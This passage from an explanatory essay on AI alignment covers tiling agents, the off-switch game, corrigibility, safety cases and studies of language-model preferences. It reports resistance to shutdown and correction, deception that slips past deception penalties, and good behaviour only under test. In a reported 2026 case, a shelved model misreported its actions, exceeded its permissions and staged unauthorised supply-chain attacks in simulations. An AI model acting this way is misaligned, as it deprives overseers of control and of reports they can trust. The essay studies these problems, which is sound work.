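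A very intelligent helper could understand exactly what its designers had in mind but not care, and go on following what they wrote. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to people learning that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. People don't then decide that contraception is abhorrent.

### Trusting a successor

A guarantee about the helper's current program is of little use if the helper can replace that program. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it relatively straightforward, in theory, for an AI to keep its target while rewriting itself. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent *tiles* if it can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on, like a repeating tile pattern.

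Suppose the helper acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer helper that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't work out in advance everything the new helper will do, so it has to reason in general terms:

1. The new helper will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
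3. So everything the new helper does will be safe.

The helper can't justify the second line, even though it looks reasonable. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the $5 note, T can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. So the helper would have to check the new helper's actions one at a time, which is what it was trying to avoid.

Adding the second line to T as an assumption doesn't work. If T assumed that every statement it can prove is true, it would assume in particular that if it can prove "0 = 1", then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove that 0 = 1. Since everything follows from a contradiction, it could also prove that every action is safe.

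However, the helper can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A helper that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. A helper that uses T can't approve another that uses T. A helper that starts with T₁₀₀ could rewrite itself a hundred times, but it could prove less after each rewrite.

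Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss several partial solutions. In one, from Benja Fallenstein, the helper reasons about an unspecified whole number κ. Roughly, it proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps, and relies on its successor only for the remaining κ − 1. Because κ has no definite value, the successor can use the same system, and the argument works for any finite number of steps. This avoids the loss of strength, but it looks like a trick, since κ doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

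An agent that trusts its successors too easily has a different problem, called the procrastination paradox. Say the helper has to give Fred his diamond eventually, but can choose the day. It builds a successor that will act tomorrow only if it has proved that Fred will get the diamond. If the helper trusts such proofs completely, it can conclude that Fred will get the diamond and do nothing today. Tomorrow's helper and every later one can reason the same way, and then Fred never gets it.

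A real agent would use probabilities rather than strict proofs, but Soares and Fallenstein report that many of these problems carry over to early versions of probabilistic logic. Logical induction does better, since a logical inductor can trust its own later probabilities. But that result is about beliefs, and it doesn't show that a helper will still be working for Fred after its program is rewritten.

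### The off-switch game

The designers can't prove that their definition is what people meant, so they need to be able to correct the agent after they switch it on. But an agent with a fixed utility function has a reason to resist correction. If its function ranks giving Fred the wrong box above giving him the right one, it also ranks a future in which somebody repairs the function below one in which nobody does.

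A helper that is unsure what Fred values might behave better. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Imagine that the helper is thinking of selling Fred's house to pay for his thirty years of study. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the sale being worth +10 to Fred and 0.4 to it being worth −10. It can sell the house at once, or it can tell Fred about the plan and let him switch it off, which is worth 0. If Fred is rational and knows what the sale is worth to him, he will stop it only if it is bad:

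sell at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

defer to Fred: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the helper defers, and it has a reason to keep the switch working.

This depends on how reliable Fred is. If he makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which beats selling at once only if e is below 0.4. If the helper becomes 95 per cent sure that the sale is good, selling is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if Fred is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. In both cases, the helper defers only if it thinks Fred is less likely than itself to be wrong.

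This is a serious limitation for a value-extrapolating agent, because the reason to extrapolate is that people are often wrong about what they would want. Fred, for example, asked for box A when the diamond was in box B. If the helper is confident that Fred would approve of the sale after thirty years of study, it will regard his refusal today as a mistake and have little reason to let him make it.

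Ryan Carey raised a more basic problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what that reward is.) The helper has a reason to defer only if its prior and its set of possible reward functions are roughly right. Suppose a programming error makes it certain that the sale is worth +10. It then expects 10 from selling at once, and less from deferring if there is any chance that Fred will refuse. So it sells Fred's house despite his objections, even if the sale is really worth −10. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but this kind of mistake gives the helper a reason to ignore the switch.

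Soares and Fallenstein likewise warn that an agent uncertain about morality would still resist changes to the framework it uses to handle that uncertainty. They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would look for ways to deceive people that fall outside the definition of deception.

"Corrigibility" describes Armstrong's *utility indifference* as a partial solution to the problem of an agent resisting shutdown. If the agent expects a utility of 8 when nobody presses its shutdown switch and 3 when somebody does, it will try to stop people from pressing the switch. The designers can add 5 to its utility whenever somebody presses the switch. The agent then expects 8 either way, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. But it also has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

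Carey thought designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command even if the prior is wrong, as long as one small, verified module works. This approach resembles Rayhawk's analogy with Coq. It is more promising for an off switch than for extrapolation because "somebody pressed the switch" is much easier to define than "Fred would approve".

### The Last Judge

Under CEV, people's extrapolated wishes can replace the AI or shut it down, but this safeguard works only if the extrapolation is right. Yudkowsky therefore also considered an external check called the *Last Judge*. Before the AI starts, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

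Yudkowsky would let the judge stop the AI but not change its plans. If the programmers could keep rejecting extrapolations until they found one they liked, they would in effect be choosing the outcome, so he would allow them about three attempts. Choosing one of three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while choosing one of sixteen would give them 4 bits.

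The judge is a person who looks at the result itself, so they can help show whether the definition matches what people meant. But a good future might look terrible to the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He thinks even a good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us.

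We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence the judge's answer provides. Suppose half of all extrapolations are good, and the judge approves 40 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. A yes raises the probability that the extrapolation is good from 0.5 to 0.8, and a no lowers it to 0.4. But if the AI is trying to please the judge, the bad outcomes may look as attractive as the good ones. If the judge approves 40 per cent of both, a yes is no evidence that the extrapolation is good.

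Yudkowsky admitted that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely, and he left open whether one would be necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. The programmers shouldn't irrevocably start the AI until they have verified that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. This rule is good but hard to apply to extrapolation, because the programmers would have to recognise good answers to questions they answer badly themselves. The judge's check also happens only once. Yudkowsky thought the programmers must eventually make their last decision, after which the AI no longer depends on them.

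### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They point out that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Tests alone may not provide enough assurance. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long record of success may be weak evidence. A self-driving car that needs help once every million miles, on average, has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without any, so a car that completes that distance unaided may not be more reliable than that. The result may also stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive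 around self-driving cars.

A *guaranteed-safe* system in their sense has a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. For example, the specification could require that the helper have less than a one-in-a-million chance of injuring Fred in any year. As with Coq, people could check the guarantee without understanding how the helper finds its plans.

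The world model would often have to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model could list the things a person might do without predicting which one will happen, much like the sets of distributions in infra-Bayesianism. If Fred might or might not reach for a hot kettle, the verifier has to show that he will be safe either way. This could work well for preventing injuries but would be much less helpful for extrapolation, because the helper couldn't work out what to give Fred from a list of everything he might conclude after thirty years.

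Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications by how much safety each would provide. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3. Level 7, the highest, is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A complete definition of extrapolated volition would have to be at or near this level. They suggest that a specification could refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. But the guarantee would then depend on whether "wise" is defined correctly, and the definition could still differ from what people meant.

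They also require that an AI be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards. A helper that has to keep Fred's risk of injury below some level can do this, but one that has to make his life as good as possible might never finish.

Critics might object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. The second reply shows that accurate models may be possible, but not that people could understand them well enough to trust them. Their best reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

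### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can use proofs, tests and expert judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI that learns to be honest through debate. The argument has four main claims: that the AI is good at debating, that this implies it is mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that people will use it where some errors are tolerable. If each claim had a probability of 95 per cent given the ones before it, the probability that all four were true would be about 81 per cent.

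The claim about tolerable errors would be hard to defend for a value-extrapolating agent. A company can check a sample of an assistant's answers and correct the bad ones, but Fred's helper may make an irreversible decision based on one answer that nobody can check.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks, keep tamper-proof records of what the models do, and use live monitoring that can pause a run before it causes harm. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

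| | Guaranteed-safe AI | OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What developers aim to show | The chance of violating a formal specification is below a stated limit | Training discourages bad behaviour, and containment and monitoring limit the harm from what remains |
| Main evidence | A proof or a limit on probability that others can check | Data reviews, attempts to break the containment, and monitoring |
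| Scope | All effects relevant to the specification | Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, but not later use |
| Main difficulty | Writing the specification and the world model | Unexpected behaviour as models become more capable |

The guidelines are a weaker standard, but developers can apply them to the models they have now. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but that fully carrying it out would be a large improvement.

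OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The company acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it used several layers of protection. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that such layers help most when they fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million, but the second adds nothing if it misses every action that the first misses.

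OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will look at whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. The results will be important evidence, but a model could pass every such test and still serve intentions that people would reject on reflection.

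On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it went far beyond human understanding. A helper that could predict the conclusions of a much wiser Fred might be such a system. The proposed limits could confine it to extrapolations that people can still follow.

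Designers could test some of these shorter extrapolations. They might have the helper predict how the views of 1,000 volunteers will change over a year of study, then compare its predictions with their actual views at the end. If it is right about 950 of them, that is good evidence for its one-year predictions, though much weaker evidence for its thirty-year predictions. But a helper might be just as good at predicting the effects of a year of propaganda, so somebody would also have to judge whether the study had done the volunteers any good.

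## Can an AI pursue human values reliably without a complete formal specification?

Perhaps an AI could help people without a complete formal specification of their values, just as a nurse can look after a patient without a formal definition of health, and people can help a friend without a theory of the friend's extrapolated volition. Christiano argued this to Dai in 2013, in the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a year after publishing a formal goal for an AI himself.

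### Leaving people in control

Christiano's main claim was that people don't need to define a thing formally to achieve it. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, so he wanted a strong reason to think that all of them require solving the same hard problem. He asked Dai for one example of a philosophical problem that people must solve before AI reaches human level, but for which nobody can get feedback on an answer.

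As an alternative, Christiano suggested building AI that pursues what people would have pursued if they had thought longer. Such an AI could leave its owners in control so that they can keep thinking and making choices. He granted that there are questions about which kind of longer thinking people would endorse, but said we face these with or without AI, because anyone who reflects and changes already accepts some process of reflection. The main remaining question is whether the owners, if they did think longer, would agree that the AI had basically followed their wishes. He considered this an empirical question, though one that is hard to test.

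This kind of helper wouldn't have to predict whether Fred will want to be a painter or a doctor after thirty years of study. It could keep him healthy, look after his savings, and ask him before doing anything irreversible. If it brings him the wrong tea, he can tell it the same afternoon.

Dai replied that he couldn't name one problem common to all the designs, because each has its own. In Christiano's design, the problem is defining "thought longer" and "remain in control". A powerful AI will inevitably influence which options people have and what they choose. Suppose the helper shows Fred a list of courses, and he picks whichever is first 60 per cent of the time. The helper has to put some course first, so even though Fred fills in the application himself, it isn't clear how much of the choice is his. A designer who must say which influences leave him in control faces much the same question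 Yudkowsky faced when he wanted to keep trash-talk TV out of the extrapolation.

Dai also thought that AI makes these questions more urgent, since without it people would have much longer to answer them. Calling the remaining question empirical did not reassure him, because whether a program has security holes is also an empirical question that is hard to test, and he saw little reason for optimism there either.

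He was right that "remain in control" hides a difficult problem, but a designer may not need to solve it completely. Locking Fred in his room or lying to him about his bank balance takes away his control by any reasonable definition, and a helper that avoided all such clear cases might be safe enough for a while. This argument becomes less convincing as the helper gets better at persuasion. If it could talk Fred into almost any career, nearly everything it said to him would be an unclear case.

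### Competitors who don't wait

Dai also objected that careful developers would lose out to careless ones. Some people care mainly about the near future, and others think their values, such as filling the universe with pleasure, are simple enough to give to an AI at once. Both groups would use each new AI capability immediately. Dai expected capabilities to arrive in spurts, with new designs each time, so careful developers couldn't do all their safety work in advance.

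Even short delays could matter. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and AI doubles each group's wealth every year. The careful group stops for a year of safety work after each of five advances, and its wealth doesn't grow during those years. It ends up with 1/32 of what the careless group has, so its share of the total falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Dai thought that only a *singleton*, a single authority able to block such deployments, could prevent this. Christiano agreed that a singleton and slower progress would help, but pointed out that the same was true for any dangerous technology, including early explosives. He thought this was far from showing that nothing else could work. He tentatively favored any measure that sped up serious safety work twice as much as it sped up AI, but Dai seemed to him to regard such measures as a loss at any ratio.

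Competition is a serious problem for Christiano's plan, but a worse one for a complete formal specification, which would probably take longer. The argument from competition is therefore no reason to prefer the formal route, and Dai used it to oppose hurrying towards advanced AI by either route.

In a later comment, Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. The warning is reasonable because an informal proposal contains fewer exact claims for critics to refute.

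### Bringing up a mind

Ben Goertzel, who was designing an AI system called OpenCog, hoped to teach an AI good values much as people teach children. He defended this view in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Goertzel wanted to give the AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, although it would act on its goals more rationally than people do. Its makers would then "raise this AGI mind in a caring way" and make it part of society.

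Goertzel didn't object to using the three tools, but he denied that they were a foundation. OpenCog's program-learning component favored simple programs, an idea he took from the theory of Solomonoff induction, and another component reasoned with probabilities. One well-known argument for probability theory assumes that a reasoner reaches the same estimate by every route to a conclusion, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could do. Goertzel said that no theorem shows how a mind with very limited resources should reason. Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science works better than faith because it approximates the ideal more closely. This is a good reason to keep the ideal, but it doesn't prove how a mind with very limited resources should reason.

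Members of the Singularity Institute told Goertzel that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for its view that an AI built without a theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity.

A reader made a better objection in the comments: thinking of an AI as human-like doesn't make it human-like. A defender of Goertzel answered that an AI built on human-like principles probably will be human-like, unless something goes wrong. This answer depends on how likely it is that something goes wrong. If someone raises a baby and a kitten in the same house with the same care, only the baby will learn to keep promises. Something in a child's brain makes such lessons work, and a designer who wants to copy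 it has to know what it is.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Language models are a partial test of whether a mind can acquire values without a specification. They learn from human writing and feedback, and nobody gives them a utility function, though they aren't human-like in Goertzel's sense. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether they behave as if they had a utility function.

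They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually put each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that an event's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

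P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If x's average is 1 higher than the alternative's and the two variances add up to 1, the model gives x about an 84 per cent chance of being chosen.

This formula described larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Random answers would give circular preferences among three events a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models gave circular preferences less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

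The preferences can still be bad. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The same model's answer to a direct question might contradict this preference, so a developer who relied on such answers could miss it.

GPT-4o's choices about money also raise doubts about its consistency over time. They fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which an extra month of waiting matters less the further away it is. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2n if it has to wait n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which it values at $917. But it prefers $1,100 in thirteen months (worth $306 to it today) to $1,000 in twelve months (worth $294). A year later it will prefer the $1,000, without having learned anything new, and it might pay a fee to switch. People also tend to discount the future this way.

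Mazeika and colleagues then changed a small model's preferences by training it to match the votes of a simulated assembly of citizens. Another language model cast the votes, using profiles based on US census data. On questions outside its training set, the small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This supports Christiano, because the training didn't require a formula for the assembly's values. But the researchers still had to choose the assembly, and its votes represented what a language model predicts Americans think today, without long reflection.

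### How much of the consistency is real?

When the models had no strong preference, they often gave the same letter whichever event it stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one option. They average the results over both orders of the options, so a model that answers "A" in both orders counts as evenly split, and the fitted utilities then predict its other choices better. This is decent evidence for their interpretation, but a model with a habit of answering "A" in close cases would produce the same improvement.

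*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. A language model wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of 100 of the original statements, and people reviewed them. If a statement said that a town gets a clinic, for example, a weaker version might offer a first-aid post and a stronger one a full hospital. Each model being tested chose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 rival statements, 20 times per pair. A model that chooses the clinic over a rival half the time should choose the hospital over that rival at least as often. With 100 statements and 30 rivals, each model faced 3,000 tests, and it passed a test only if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

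OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed the following shares of the tests:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better when given time to reason, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Model size had no consistent effect. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

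Under their strict standard, a model fails a test if its rate of choosing the statement falls from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step, even if it rises at all the others. They also discarded any set of versions that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked differently from the intended order. A model with unusual but consistent values could therefore fail because it ranks the versions from worse to better differently than GPT-5.5 does.

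The two sets of results may be compatible. Three events picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ greatly in value, so even a careless judge will rarely have circular preferences among a kayak, an asteroid strike and a gift of $10. Mistakes are much more likely when comparing a clinic with a slightly better clinic. An AI that looks after Fred will often face close choices like this, as well as events that no one had listed.

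Other recent evidence is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied which real tasks models choose, and again found that more capable models have more consistent preferences. It also cites a study from the same year that found only moderate consistency in models' actual choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven newer models in four areas, including animals and government policy. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting, but the paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder, and found no reliable effect. A model can rank outcomes consistently on a questionnaire without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

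*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports describing a model's preferences with several rankings instead of one. If that is right, a model might resemble Fred, Gail and Steve, whose preferences about the valley were each consistent but became circular when combined. The model's answer would then depend on which ranking a question triggered.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked language models from several companies about decision problems like Newcomb's. Some questions had uncontroversial answers, while others concerned points that philosophers dispute. The models' answers varied considerably, but those that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If developers don't choose a decision theory for a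 model, its training will in effect determine one, so two helpers from different companies might respond differently to the same blackmailer. Their answers to a questionnaire would be weak evidence of what they would do when Fred's savings were at stake.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Questionnaires don't show whether a model will stay within its instructions when it has work to do. In September 2026, after testing this internally, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Most of the public information comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. The Free Press Journal's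 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

The same model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

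Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, a new model finishes 100 more than the old one but exceeds its permissions 20 more times. The new model is better only if exceeding permissions is less than five times as bad as leaving a task unfinished. Decision theory provides a way to make this comparison, but the developer has to decide how bad each failure is relative to the other. A developer who works by trial and error also needs to make this judgment, but a rough estimate is enough and can be revised after the next round of tests.

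The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated security exercises, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The tests didn't use OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

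These results are evidence against the hope that training alone will make an AI reliable. "Stay within your permission and report honestly what you did" is a far simpler instruction than "act on what Fred would want after thirty years of study". Christiano's plan depends on AI following the simpler one, because Fred can't remain in control of a helper that misreports what it has done. If a capable developer couldn't make a new model at least as good at this as its predecessor, greater capability evidently doesn't ensure obedience. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI has written that it doesn't believe the industry has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

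On the other hand, OpenAI found the fault before release. It needed only a standard and some tests to see that the model fell short, not a theory of human values. It now plans to look for the cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, while keeping the same base model. Engineers usually improve things this way, and it can work as long as the tests catch the faults that matter, but they would miss a model that behaved well only when it detected signs that it was being tested.

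A complete formal theory might not have prevented any of this. When a model recognises that an action is out of scope and does it anyway, a better definition of "scope" doesn't help, because training didn't make the model follow the definition it already had. A more exact rule might have removed the excuse that the action wasn't explicitly forbidden, but nobody knows how to train a network to follow a formal rule reliably. Nobody has built an AI from a complete theory either, so we can't compare one with GPT-6.1 Astra.

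### Could AI finish the theory?

AI systems might complete the theory that people have left unfinished. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of AI-produced mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs checked by a program similar to Coq.

Some gaps in the theory suit this kind of work. An AI could use a proof or a counterexample to settle the question that Wyeth and Hutter left open about joint AIXI, or the conjectures about inferring a learner's preferences. People would then have good reason to accept the result.

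Suppose an AI proposes two definitions of Fred's volition. In one, a simulated Fred studies alone for thirty years, and in the other he studies with friends. For each definition, the AI supplies a machine-checked proof that it always produces exactly one answer, which never depends on the order in which Fred reads his books. The first definition implies that Fred would want Steve dead, and the second that he would want to apologise to Steve. Both proofs are correct, but neither helps anyone decide which definition is right.

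People would have to judge the definitions themselves, and even accurate reviewers could accept more wrong definitions than right ones. Suppose an AI generates 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are right. Reviewers accept 90 per cent of the right ones and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones, which would be impressive accuracy for philosophy. They would accept 9 right definitions and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted definition would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being right. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts almost no false proofs, however many an AI submits. As with the Last Judge, the odds would be worse if the AI were trying to please the reviewers.

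Research on AI safety falls between these cases. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI systems that work as automated alignment researchers. Such a system can make fast progress if an experiment gives each idea a score, for example by counting how often a trained model exceeds its permissions. But no experiment can score definitions of Fred's volition this way.

AI could still be very useful for finding cases where a proposed definition goes obviously wrong. It could search continuously and eliminate bad definitions much faster than philosophers do. A definition that survived would deserve more confidence, though how much more depends on whether the AI searched the kinds of cases where the definition was likely to fail.

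A more general argument for optimism is that if people can do philosophy, an AI only slightly more capable than people should be able to do it too. Dai's worry that an AI might never notice faults in its own foundations applies less to language models than to an agent built strictly from the three tools, because they have learned from centuries of people criticising each other's foundations. But the philosophers they learned from still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and a model that reasons as well as those philosophers might simply adopt one of their positions.

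Christiano's approach suggests using help from AI without treating any of its answers as final. People could adopt a definition for a while, watch what it leads to, and replace it if they find something better. This works only if the AI honestly reports the weaknesses in its own proposals. A model that misreports what it did in a programming task may also leave out the best objection to its own proposal, and the omission would be much harder to notice.
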